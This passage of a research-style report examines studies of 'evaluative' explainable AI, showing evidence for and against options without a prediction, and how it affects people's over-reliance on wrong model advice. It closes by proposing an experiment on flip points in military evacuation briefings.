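*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the proposal with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third, the evaluative group, saw evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction. The model was wrong about half of the 12 houses.

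| Measure | Prediction and evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 20 percentage points, whether people saw evidence on one price or on all three. Most of that benefit therefore seems to come from withholding the recommendation. Showing evidence on every option instead of just one helped people make better use of the model when it was right. On the error score, which also took participants' confidence into account, the evaluative group did slightly but significantly better than both other groups.

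The choice between an evaluative display and a prediction depends on how often a staff's system is wrong. Compared with a prediction, the evaluative display reduced the share of correct answers by 6.6 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, it raised that share by at most 20.6 points, because someone who rejects one wrong price may choose another. If those rates stayed the same, the evaluative display would produce more correct answers only if the model was wrong at least 24 per cent of the time. A planning system that is wrong less often might do more good by recommending an option, unless following its rare mistakes did much more harm than rejecting its good advice.

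Balanced evidence can also mislead people when the model behind it is wrong. In a follow-up with 95 people who explained their choices, the evidence on one house strongly favoured a medium price and counted against a high one. Le and colleagues report that everyone chose medium, although the correct answer was high.

Other tests of two-sided evidence have been encouraging. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which people relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts after reading why a claim might be true and why it might be false. They also cite an interactive version of Miller's proposal, which users seemed to find no less pleasant.

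### What a test with military decision-makers would need

The participants in these experiments were online volunteers, students, engineers and researchers, but experts may behave differently. Le and colleagues cite studies of radiologists who were less likely to use an AI's advice if they had already judged an X-ray themselves, even when the AI was more accurate. Miller reports that many expert board-game players did not really engage with an AI assistant's recommendations, and that explanations did not help. An experienced commander might therefore ignore both good and bad advice more often than these participants did.

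None of the experiments put people under the pressure of a real emergency. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, considers the extra effort of evaluative AI worthwhile when the stakes are high and the decision-maker has time to explore. In an evacuation the stakes are high, but there may not be time to explore. The US Air Force's DASH experiments involved military personnel and quick decisions, but their published results do not measure the effect of explanations.

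The most important gap is that none of these studies told people what would reverse a recommendation and then checked whether they decided better. None involved senior leaders either. A flip point of 0.69 could help a minister who has just read a report putting the airfield's chances at 0.6. It could also do harm by drawing the minister's attention to the airfield and away from something missing from the model, such as permission to fly over a neighbouring country.

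An experiment could find out which effect is stronger. Each participant would read several evacuation briefings with a separate intelligence report. In some briefings the recommendation would be right, and in others it would rest on a figure that the report contradicts. One group would see only the recommendation, a second would also see a comparison with the runner-up, and a third would see that comparison with its flip points. Some recommendations should depend on an assumption that no flip point covers, and some briefings should include a wrong flip point, as a briefing written by a language model might. The researchers would count how often people rejected bad recommendations and accepted good ones, and note what people asked to check before deciding. Half the participants could have five minutes and the rest an hour.

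If 58 per cent of participants follow a bad recommendation without flip points, as in the exercise study, and 40 per cent follow it with them, such a study would need roughly 120 people in each group, each judging one bad recommendation, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. There are too few defence ministers for a study of that size, but staff college students could take part in large numbers. A few former ministers and senior commanders could work through the same briefings while explaining their reasoning aloud. Their sessions could show whether leaders treat a flip point as a reason to check the airfield or to stop worrying about it, though not how often leaders go wrong.
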